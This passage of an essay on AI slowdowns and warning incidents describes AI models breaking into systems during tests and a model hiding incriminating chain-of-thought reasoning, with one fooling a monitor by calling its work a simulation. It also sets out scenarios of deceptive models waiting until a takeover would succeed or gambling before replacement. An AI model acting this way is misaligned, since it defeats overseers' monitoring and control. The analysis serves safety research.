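Anthropic's models show a similar fall in harmful actions after an incident. When Anthropic recreated one of its cases in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 an outlier, so some of the improvement may be a return to normal.

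The tests of 2026 do not support a general rule that more capable systems fail more or less often. Developers seem able to reduce a kind of failure once they have seen it, which suggests that spending longer at each capability level would lower λ for known faults. But AISI warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays the same, because stronger models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect.

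### How much comes to light

A slowdown could raise or lower the share of incidents that the public learns about. The share would probably fall if models spent longer in internal use, since a company's staff are less free to talk than its customers. The rules of the slowdown could also discourage developers from reporting accidents, for example if each report added three months to a pause.

On the other hand, finding incidents takes time. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three break-ins after searching about 141,000 transcripts, records of what its models had done. In August, while gathering material for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Anthropic came across transcripts that the search had missed. They included a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

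The original search therefore caught at most three quarters of the incidents. The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by the time anyone noticed it, Anthropic had built Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. If each capability level had lasted a year, people would have noticed it while Opus 4.6 was still at the frontier. A slower pace can raise the share of incidents noticed in time even if nobody becomes more open. AISI similarly says that outside testers may not be able to check their results properly if companies release models ever faster.

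More capable models may also be harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts, and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. OpenAI's monitor relied on the chain of thought to flag misbehaviour in the 54,218 coding tasks. Even if Astra had misbehaved as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, the flags would have halved if the monitor had been about half as good at catching Astra's misbehaviour.

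So one release could be both safer and harder to monitor, and each change would reduce the number of flags. Most of the fall probably reflects a real gain in safety. Astra also did better in tests that scored its actions, such as attacks on the planted target, and OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. But reduced visibility could plausibly explain some of the fall. Anthropic found that its new monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, the incident that worried it most, because the model insisted that everything was a simulation and the monitor accepted this too.

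In its partial pause in August 2026, OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which reduced use. The requirements should also have reduced the failure rate. OpenAI also put monitors on all of Astra's work as an agent, including training and testing, so its staff could see more of what went wrong. Whether people outside the company could see more depended on what OpenAI published.

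Disclosure can make up for much lost use. Suppose a slowdown makes a level last three times as long, and a limited release cuts use to a quarter of what it would be under a fast public release. If the developer also monitors every run and reports every incident, the share of incidents seen might rise from half to all of them. The slowdown would then bring 3 × ¼ × 2 = 1.5 times as many warnings as the fast public release.

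### What the incident counts can't settle

The obvious way to check this would be to compare the number of incidents in years when AI advanced quickly and years when it advanced slowly. Two public sources try to keep count. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI and groups them into numbered incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses press articles to track both incidents and hazards, which are events that could lead to harm.

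The entry for AISI's July runs, on the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page, appears to be number 1,633. That suggests a running total of roughly 1,600 by late summer 2026, though incident numbers are only a rough guide to how many incidents there are. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) analysed the OECD monitor's entries from January 2018 to October 2024. It found about 20 a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024. Its projections to 2030 range from a decline to more than 2,500 a month, depending on how strictly governments regulate.

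The monthly count rose 25-fold, from 20 to 500, over a period when chatbots became an everyday tool. Assuming the monitor caught the same share of events throughout, the failure rate stayed the same if use also grew 25-fold, fell to a quarter if use grew 100-fold, and rose fivefold if use grew fivefold. The counts are equally consistent with all three because they don't include any measure of use.

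It isn't clear what counts as one incident. The database lists AISI's July episode as a single entry, but it involved 10 runs and 19 actions. An engineer could learn as much from a year with one long episode as from a year with ten brief ones, even though the two years could look very different in the database.

Press coverage can also make the number of recorded warnings depend on how often companies release models. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is an entry for a model's launch, which the monitor listed because of an article about Astra's hacking ability. The OECD's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) followed four days later and covered the same model's hacking ability again, along with its failure to credit earlier mathematicians. Listing a launch as a hazard may be reasonable, but it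 means that the count goes up whenever a company releases something alarming. If companies released half as many models, the monitor would probably show fewer entries even if the systems already in use went wrong as often as before.

The bias could also increase the number of reported incidents. With fewer launches to write about, technology reporters might pay more attention to ordinary failures. Coverage of one dramatic case probably makes editors more willing to print the next, so a cluster of reports can follow a single event even if AI systems behave no differently.

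The people who handle reports can distort the record too. Cebrian and colleagues simulated a supervisor with more reports than it could investigate. When the supervisor dealt with the most serious risks first, it gave most of its attention to experts' reports and could neglect problems reported by ordinary users. Those users may then stop reporting, which skews the record of what is going wrong. During a slowdown, a regulator that concentrated on a few frontier developers could similarly miss failures elsewhere.

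Cebrian and colleagues also describe a case in which improved safety is hard to distinguish from reduced visibility. In June 2023 OpenAI updated ChatGPT, which made it harder to use jailbreak prompts (texts written to defeat a chatbot's safeguards). The number of such prompts in a collection gathered from online communities then fell. The researchers credit the update, and they may well be right, but people who had found a working prompt also had a new reason to keep it to themselves, since posting it would help OpenAI block it.

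## Do small failures come before large ones?

The formula for N counts incidents of every size, but extra time at a capability level helps only if the first failures are small enough to survive. People who argue for slowing down usually assume they will be. That assumption is reasonable for boilers, but an advanced AI system, unlike a boiler, could perhaps behave well until it was able to cause a catastrophe.

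### Could a deceptive system give no warning?

*Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) predicts that the most advanced AI systems of a given period will closely resemble one another. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies, and most other organisations will buy access instead of training their own. Rivals that train their own will probably copy a method that has already worked. If developers use the first system to build the next, its faults may carry over.

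Hubinger worries about deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other goal but behaves well in training so that people will release it. If training misses this in the first advanced system, all of its copies are likely to share the hidden goal. They could wait and turn on people together when nobody could undo the result. He thinks this could happen even if progress were slow and continuous.

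Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied in the comments that the argument assumes the world's AI systems will collectively jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated betrayal, with nothing in between. He said nobody would predict that humans won't deceive one another until they can take over the world, and he saw no reason to predict this of AI.

Shah listed five ways a warning could arise:

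- A system is so incompetent that its bad behaviour makes the danger of stronger ones plain.
- A system tries a deceptive plan and gets caught.
- A system is about to be replaced, and gambles on a plan that it expects to fail.
- A person demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned.
- Another AI system demonstrates it.

He thought similarity among systems made only the last of these less likely. Hubinger thought it also made bungled plans and desperate gambles less likely, because copies acting together make fewer mistakes and a model loses less by being replaced if its replacement will have similar goals. He expected developers to catch a model too clumsy to hide its deception during training. They disagreed partly because they differed on whether a problem caught in training counts as a warning.

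Daniel Kokotajlo, who would later propose the decade-long slowdown, added that Hubinger's conclusion doesn't need a jump. He separated three abilities that might all improve smoothly: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If deception and judgement mature before the ability to take over, an AI will wait until it is likely to win, and its first attempt will succeed. He compared this to a mutiny on a ship. Discontent grows steadily, but the captain may get no warning because the mutineers keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side.

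Shah accepted this for takeovers but thought it mattered little, because the warnings he expected were deceptions about lesser things. Kokotajlo agreed in turn that small warnings would probably come, though he expected them to make institutions only moderately more careful. Hubinger was the most pessimistic of the three and expected no warning of deception at all by default. When Kokotajlo asked for numbers, Shah gave these in the *Homogeneity* thread:

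| Severity of the warning | An example from Shah | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with some real damage | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would disapprove | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | A system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major, with a lot of damage | A system blows up a building and hides the plan from its own designers | 60% |
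| A failed attempt to take over the world | A system tries and fails to release a pandemic that would kill everyone | 20% |

Each figure assumes that ability doesn't jump, and that the underlying problem is still unsolved when systems able to do that much damage are already doing a significant amount of work. Even on Shah's figures, the most alarming warnings are the least likely.

The three disagree about λ, the failure rate in the formula. If deceptive systems occasionally slip up, λ is small but positive, and tripling the time at a level triples the expected number of warnings. If they hold back until they can win, λ is zero for the whole level, and more time there produces no warnings. The rule of three then fails too, because it assumes that a system's past runs are a fair sample of its future ones.

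In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Shah's main reason for optimism about AI safety is the prospect of seeing problems in advance. In another forum discussion, he imagined such a failure. Restaurants install an AI cashier, and customers discover that mentioning a painful break-up gets them a free meal. Millions of dollars disappear before the company withdraws it. After a few months, engineers work out that the model had learned to value tips a hundred times as much as other money, and that guilty customers tip well.

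Kokotajlo objected that a few months was a long time. Shah answered that such a weak system would appear while AI was still far from human level, when a few months would matter less. But he also said he would be quite pessimistic about a very fast takeoff, and recalled once putting the chance of doom in that case at something like 80%. His confidence that small failures will come first therefore depends on progress being gradual, which a slowdown would make more likely.

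### Earlier warnings and quieter ones

Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which gains power in ways nobody intended, gives reasons to expect warnings and reasons to expect them to stop. He argues that weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at foreseeing when somebody will stop them, so he expects them to misbehave when people can still correct them. He also counts misbehaviour that researchers deliberately provoke in a contained setting as a warning, so his definition is broader than the definition of a warning incident used here.

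Other things equal, Carlsmith wants warnings to come early, because early systems are easier to control and people have more time to work out what the behaviour means and address its cause. But some warnings can't come very early. To behave well in training while planning to seize power after release, a system needs some understanding of itself, humans and the difference between training and use. A slowdown long before systems have that understanding would bring warnings about other dangers.

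Carlsmith thinks relying on warnings is overoptimistic even when progress is gradual. Developers can recognise a fault without fixing it, and some fixes only hide it. If developers penalise a model for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Some developers might also carry on despite a warning, because they think the risk is lower or care more about profit.

He also expects stronger systems to give fewer warnings whether or not anyone has made them safer, because they can better predict what people want to see and what they will notice. Developers could then see incidents fall and conclude that they had solved the problem. In a footnote he adds that the understanding that makes power attractive to a system may be nearly the same as the understanding that helps it avoid getting caught. The period of open misbehaviour could then be very short or absent, even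 if AI improved gradually. A slowdown would lengthen that period, but if it was very short to begin with, tripling it would still leave it short.

### Misjudged attempts and ordinary accidents

Kokotajlo's argument holds only if AI systems judge their chances of success well. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests they may not, because AI abilities are uneven. A model that is excellent at some tasks may overestimate its ability at others, or misunderstand an important constraint, and so fail partway through an attempt. The post also predicts more such failures if progress is slow or stalls, because more can go wrong before people lose control completely.

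A model might also deliberately act before it is strong enough to succeed, if it expects developers to change its goals first. A slowdown could weaken that motive, because a model that expects to be replaced in two months has more reason to take the risk than one that expects to stay in service for a year. If these premature attempts are an important source of warnings, replacing models more slowly might bring fewer warnings.

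Large failures can also come first without any deception. *Gradual takeoff, fast failure*, a forum post written when GPT-4 was new, points out that fairly simple code can connect existing models to one another and to outside tools, making a system that can do much more than any one model. Someone might give such a system a hard task and leave it running, and it might then cause a catastrophe by malfunctioning, as ordinary software that controls powerful equipment sometimes does. Each model could have caused no incidents when used alone. More time at a capability level lets users run into more small failures, but it also lets them build more combinations whose first serious failure is large.

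### Yudkowsky and Soares

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "maybe" to the question of whether there will be warnings. But "superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write, because a system able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that left people time to shut it down.

They also doubt that damage grows in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, they argue, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon. Any disaster clear enough to alarm people would therefore probably come from an AI much weaker than superintelligence, and developers could blame it on something else. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with a chatbot's help, companies might say the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and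 that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

They also doubt whether developers could learn from an incident at all. When fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. The engineers understood every component, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon did so. AI developers can't yet trace a model's behaviour to its parts like this. If that remains true, tripling the number of incidents may not help them identify any more causes.

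The claim about superintelligence is close to true by definition, since it describes a system that doesn't make recoverable mistakes. It leaves open how systems just below that level will behave. Kokotajlo had a similar difficulty in his discussion with Shah, where he kept imagining AIs that were either clever enough to hide their treachery or too stupid for the problem to arise. He acknowledged that plenty of human criminals are neither, but thought AI might pass through the human range quickly. A slowdown would keep AI in that range for longer.

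### What has happened since

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and broken into several other organisations' systems during tests, without causing a catastrophe. This supports Shah's expectation that AI systems would do things comparable to crimes before they did anything much worse. It also makes part of Yudkowsky and Soares's account out of date, since they wrote in August 2025 that AIs had tried to escape only in contrived laboratory scenarios.

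The same incidents are weak evidence against Hubinger's prediction. He was writing about models that hide a goal during training and pursue it after release, and the known cases of 2026 came from tests. A model like that would look harmless for now, so the record of incidents would be the same whether or not such models existed.

Hubinger expected systems to be aligned or misaligned to about the same degree, but that prediction has been less accurate. In AISI's July runs, one of the seven models took almost all of the unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misbehaviour depended heavily on the test. These results fit Shah's view that training systems for different tasks makes them differ, although rates of rule-breaking in tests are a poor measure of hidden goals.

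GPT-6 Astra offers some support for Carlsmith's expectation that stronger systems would reveal less. It controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and often remarks that it might be under test. But it also completed more forbidden attacks in AISI's simulations. So far, models still seem to misbehave often enough, and hide it poorly enough, to produce warnings.

### Ratios of small to large accidents

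Safety engineers long hoped to estimate how many large accidents would happen from the number of small ones. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. If a fixed ratio like this held for AI, counting small incidents would show how close a large one was, and preventing small incidents would prevent large ones in proportion.

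Safety researchers now distrust Heinrich's ratio of small accidents to large ones. Nobody can check his records, and later studies found that the ratio varies by industry and hazard. Small and large accidents also often have different causes. A refinery can reduce slips and cuts for years while its pressure valves decay. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery. An independent panel led by James Baker later found that BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that the plant's processes were safe.

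For AI, a fixed ratio of small failures to large ones is even less likely to hold across capability levels, because the damage a mistake can cause depends on what the system can do. A thousand cases of chatbots inventing legal citations would not help predict how often an agent will attack a power grid. A ratio might be somewhat useful within a single kind of failure at a single capability level, for example to compare how many intrusions an agent attempts with how many do serious damage.

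### What extra exposure costs

More exposure multiplies incidents of every size, including any that people can't recover from. Suppose an average of M incidents happen at a capability level, and a share q of them are irrecoverable. The chance of at least one irrecoverable incident is 1 − e^(−qM), which is close to qM when qM is small. M includes unreported incidents, because a catastrophe can happen whether or not anyone noticed the smaller failures before it.

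In the invented case from earlier, two incidents happen in two months and six in six months. If one incident in 1,000 is irrecoverable, tripling the time roughly triples the risk of disaster at that capability level, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The extra time also raises the chance of a warning from 63% to 95%.

The extra time is worthwhile if the added warnings prevent more disaster later than the added exposure causes now. Here the exposure adds 0.4 percentage points of risk, and the extra time has a 32% chance of producing a warning people would otherwise have missed. Such a warning therefore has to lower the risk at later levels by at least 0.4 ÷ 0.32, or 1.25 percentage points. If the next level carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, cutting that risk by an eighth in response to the warning is enough.

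| Share of incidents that are irrecoverable | Risk added by four more months | Cut in later risk that a warning must bring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 points | 0.13 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 points | 1.25 points |
| 1 in 100 | 3.8 points | 12 points |
| 1 in 10 | 27 points | 85 points |

When one incident in ten is irrecoverable, the trade is almost never worthwhile, because a warning would have to remove 85 points of later risk, which is possible only if that risk is at least 85%. The trade also gets worse as the delay grows. With one irrecoverable incident in 1,000, going from six months to eighteen adds another 1.2 points of risk but raises the chance of a warning only from 95% to almost 100%. To justify the extra year, a warning would have to cut later risk by about 24 points. These figures include only the benefit of the first warning, so they undervalue extra time that reveals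 several kinds of failure.

Nobody knows q, the share of incidents that humanity would not survive. The AI Incident Database has roughly 1,600 entries and humanity has survived all of them, so by the rule of three q has probably been below about one in 500. But many of those entries involve much weaker systems, and q could be far higher at the next capability level.

### State risks and step risks

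So far the calculation treats danger as something that builds up with use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls this a state risk. It comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, a civilisation that can't deflect asteroids is more likely to be hit the longer it stays that way. He contrasts this with a step risk, which comes from a transition and ends once the transition is over. His example is crossing a minefield, where running instead of walking doesn't reduce the danger in proportion to the time saved.

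A state risk lasts as long as a condition does, so it is a reason to leave that condition quickly. A step risk comes from a transition, and the time taken matters mainly through preparation, so a delay helps if people use it to find the dangers. Bostrom regards the creation of superintelligence as mainly a step risk. But waiting for it also prolongs state risks, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics, that advanced AI might help to reduce.

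Accidents and misuse involving models already on sale are state risks, since they continue for as long as people use the models. Hubinger's scenario is closer to a step risk, because the danger comes with the release of the first deceptive system able to win. Spending longer at the previous capability level doesn't add to that danger, but it doesn't bring warnings either if deceptive systems wait until they can win. The extra months would then help only if they went into research and better tests.

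Suppose AI passes through three capability levels, with one incident a month at each, and the danger ends after the third. Suppose also that one in 1,000 incidents is irrecoverable at the first level, one in 100 at the second and one in ten at the third. If AI spends two months at each level, the total risk of an irrecoverable incident is 20%. If it spends six months at each and nobody learns anything, the risk is 49%. To bring that back to 20%, people would have to learn enough to cut the rate of irrecoverable incidents by two thirds.

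The total depends heavily on which levels get the extra time. Spending six months at each of the first two levels and two months at the third gives a total of 23%. If lessons from the first two levels halve the rate of irrecoverable incidents at the third, the total falls to 15%, lower than under the fast schedule. This qualifies felipecalerof's advice to spend the time close to the dangerous capabilities, where experiments teach the most. It is probably best to wait at the highest level where almost every failure is still recoverable, though nobody yet has a reliable way to identify that level.

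## What have nuclear power, drugs and self-driving cars shown about pace and learning?

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that small failures can prevent large ones. With trial and error, people use a risky technology on a small scale, some of them get hurt, and everyone corrects the mistake. With "trial without error", nobody may use it until its makers have solved the problems it might cause. Wildavsky thought the second approach was more dangerous because forbidding a trial prevents learning as well as accidents, and people with little practice at small accidents cope badly with a large one that no expert foresaw.

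He called the two strategies resilience and anticipation. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, explains the case for resilience. When very large numbers of people try new things on a small scale, some of them "come to grief", but society learns of the hazards before it has committed itself to a response. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm instead of waiting to learn from it.

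Wildavsky (1979) had already defended this thesis in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began. He asked whether the accident refuted his claim that taking no risks is the highest risk of all, and answered "I think not," because, he argued, accidents only show that risk is part of life. He could have given that answer after almost any accident, so it does little to support the claim.

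### When people can afford to learn from mistakes

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), Morone and Woodhouse agree that people handle complex problems largely by making errors and correcting them, but they give four reasons why this can fail for dangerous technologies. A single trial may expose a whole continent, or the planet. The damage may be irreversible, as when a species dies out. It may also appear too slowly, as with the pesticide DDT, where persuasive evidence of harm took some 25 years to accumulate. And there may be too many possible sources of harm to watch. American industry, for example, used more than 60,000 chemicals.

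Trial and error is therefore safest when errors are small, reversible and quickly visible. AI errors only sometimes meet these conditions. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Many failures show up the same day, but Anthropic didn't notice the January 2026 break-in until August.

Morone and Woodhouse expected the American record on pesticides to be bad, but found it was better than that. Beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s, and by the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling growers to wait until their trees had finished blossoming. Long delays slowed this learning but didn't stop it. Morone and Woodhouse attribute part of the good record to an ecosystem that was more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected, an advantage the next technology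 may not have.

Waiting for errors to appear also makes them harder to correct. By the time Congress debated chemical safety in the 1970s, industries that depended on vinyl chloride, which causes cancer, accounted for about 1% of the American economy. A Senate committee observed that acting against the chemical would have been far easier before so many people relied on it.

Genetic engineering took the opposite course. In 1974 a committee of scientists asked colleagues to defer the experiments that seemed most hazardous. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six types of experiment and required stricter containment for riskier work. It then relaxed the rules in steps, as thousands of experiments caused no known harm to health. Scientists learned a good deal during this slow start without any warning incidents, because they tested for particular dangers and could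 count the experiments that caused no known harm.

Understanding what causes a danger may matter more than how new the technology is. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have managed risks better when they knew how the harm came about, even if the technology was new. That puts AI developers at a disadvantage, since they usually can't trace a failure to its cause.

### Reactors that outgrew their operating experience

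In the early 1960s the largest American nuclear reactor produced 200 megawatts of electricity. Morone and Woodhouse record that electricity companies then began ordering much larger ones.

| Year of order | Reactors ordered | Power compared with the largest in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 3 | 2 to 3 times |
| 1965 | 7 | 3 to 5 times |
| 1966 | 21 | 6 times |

A large reactor takes years to build. The first of the units ordered in 1963 began commercial operation in 1968. By then, utilities had ordered at least 28 larger ones without a single year of commercial experience at the intermediate size. In the model's terms, time and use at that level were both zero when utilities decided on the next level, so the expected number of warnings was zero whatever the failure rate.

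Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, in *Light Water* (1978), explained why buyers were so confident. Manufacturers sold the first large plants at fixed prices and lost money on them. Utilities and government officials took those prices, and the manufacturers' projections, as evidence of what reactors cost, although hardly anyone had yet built and run one of that size. The US Energy Information Administration later found that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their first estimates to build, even without interest.

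The jump in reactor size also made the original safety plan unreliable. Until the mid-1960s, regulators relied on a containment building strong enough to withstand the worst accident they considered credible. In a much larger reactor, the melted core might break through the building. Nobody could design a containment that was certain to hold, so in 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated the industry, put its main effort into preventing core melts.

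That made the regulators' task much harder. With reliable containment, they needed to know only how bad an accident could get, but to prevent accidents they had to foresee every sequence of faults that might start one, and they could always think of another. They repeatedly ordered changes to reactors that were already under construction or running. Reactors due in the early 1970s took about 3.5 hours of labour per kilowatt to build, and those due in the early 1980s were expected to take 8.5. Morone and Woodhouse attribute part of the increase to design changes meant to make accidents less likely. New environmental rules and high inflation also raised costs in those years, so the haste of the 1960s explains only some of the overrun.

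The sequence that regulators had missed occurred at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and the accident is one of the clearest examples of a warning incident. Maintenance workers accidentally shut off a water supply, and a relief valve then stuck open, though the instruments indicated it had closed. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned off the emergency cooling. They took more than two hours to realise their mistake, and part of the core was badly damaged. People living within 50 miles received an average dose of less than 1% of a year's natural background radiation.

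In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos urging the company to alert other plants. Eighteen months was enough time to learn from the incident, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

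American utilities stopped ordering reactors at the end of the 1970s. The existing ones stayed in use for decades at roughly the same size and became far more reliable. The average reactor produced about 56% of its maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. The long time at one level may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of better reporting. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry set up an institute to inspect plants and circulate reports of their mishaps, which increased the share of incidents seen.

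AI differs from nuclear power mainly in how fast experience accumulates. A reactor design gains experience one plant and one year at a time, while a new AI model may complete millions of tasks in its first week. So fast AI development, unlike the reactor orders, leaves a capability level completely untried only if the developer doesn't release a model at that level. Reactor engineers also understood the physics of a core melt well enough to see in advance that containment might fail. AI developers relied on isolated test environments in 2026, and several learned from break-ins that their models could get out.

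### Drug approvals and deadlines

Companies can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in exchange the FDA promised to decide most applications by a deadline. Reviewers got six months for drugs that looked like an important advance and twelve months for the rest, later cut to ten.

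Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2008), asked whether the rush to meet these deadlines led the FDA to approve more unsafe drugs. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

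The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an FDA official also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times might be too few or too unusual for a fair comparison.

Carpenter then corrected the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA's own records had missed many too. In the revised figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others (about 11). A gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the disagreement was mostly about which drugs belonged in which group and whether the two groups were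 otherwise alike.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later and larger analysis, first showed that the deadlines changed the timing of reviewers' decisions. For important new drugs still under review, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the chance had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approvals showed no such peak before the deadlines existed.

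They then followed 337 drugs after approval, allowing for the disease, the year and how new the treatment was. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. An odds ratio of 3.27 would raise a 5% chance to about 15%, which is close to the revised result from 2008. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that rushing causes harm at the end of a review, when officials should be settling the warnings on the label and the plans for managing risks.

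Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis also contains clear errors and omits obvious confounding factors, which are other differences between the groups that could explain the result. After they cleaned the data and added controls, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. One plausible confounder is how hard a drug is to judge. If its benefits barely outweigh its risks, reviewers may argue about it until the last week before the deadline, and it may also be more likely to need a warning later. Drugs approved just before the deadline would then need more warnings even if the deadline didn't make them riskier.

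Calendar dates offer a better test because they have little to do with how hard a drug is to judge. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators granted 18.64% of them in December, more than twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surged at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed the most. Companies may time their applications around the calendar, so this test is imperfect too. Still, the results make it more likely than not that rushed decisions let through more faulty drugs.

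If that is right, haste raises the failure rate, λ, and so produces more warnings, since each black-box label reflects something learned from harm to patients. Those extra warnings don't justify careless reviews. AI testers work to far tighter deadlines than drug reviewers. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

Some serious drug risks are discovered only after years of use. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate that half of all new black-box warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence. The FDA took new safety measures on 36 of them, and the first came after a median of 2.2 years. For antibody drugs, *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings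 in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* finds that warnings accumulate at about 3.4% a year on the market. It suggests that wider use may reveal side effects too rare to appear in trials. A trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects fewer than one patient in 1,000.

If a stronger drug replaced each of these drugs after six months, most warnings about the older drug would come too late to inform the release of the newer one. The same can happen with AI models, though their failures appear sooner and more people see them.

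The comparison with drugs is weakest on what happens after approval. Unlike a drug, an AI system can change after release, and it can behave better during a test because it has detected the test. Users of an AI system also copy one another's tricks, whereas one patient's side effect doesn't make the next patient more likely to have it. A fault in one AI model may well carry over to the next, while one drug's rate of harm is a poor guide to the next drug's, so a warning about AI could be more useful than one about a drug.

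### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars fit the formula best, because companies count the miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that such cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The figure follows from the rule of three, because Americans suffer about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

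| Type of event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit, would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the public used them. Judging by the table, companies could also get round this problem by learning from less serious events. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company can find out within months whether its cars injure fewer people. It can learn about deaths this way only if injuries and deaths have similar causes, as they often do on roads but did not at the Texas City refinery.

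In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves argued for releasing self-driving cars early. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They did this for 500 possible futures, with different assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and spread. Early release saved more lives in most of them, sometimes by more than half a million over three decades.

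Much of this result follows from assuming that the cars start out safer than human drivers. A car that is 10% safer than a human driver saves lives from its first day, even if nobody learns anything from its crashes, and any learning adds to that benefit. If the cars were 10% more dangerous at first, releasing them early would cause extra deaths, and the case for doing so would depend on how fast the cars improved. Developers seldom know whether a new AI model starts out safer or more dangerous than what it replaces.

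Two companies then released driverless cars early on the same streets. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

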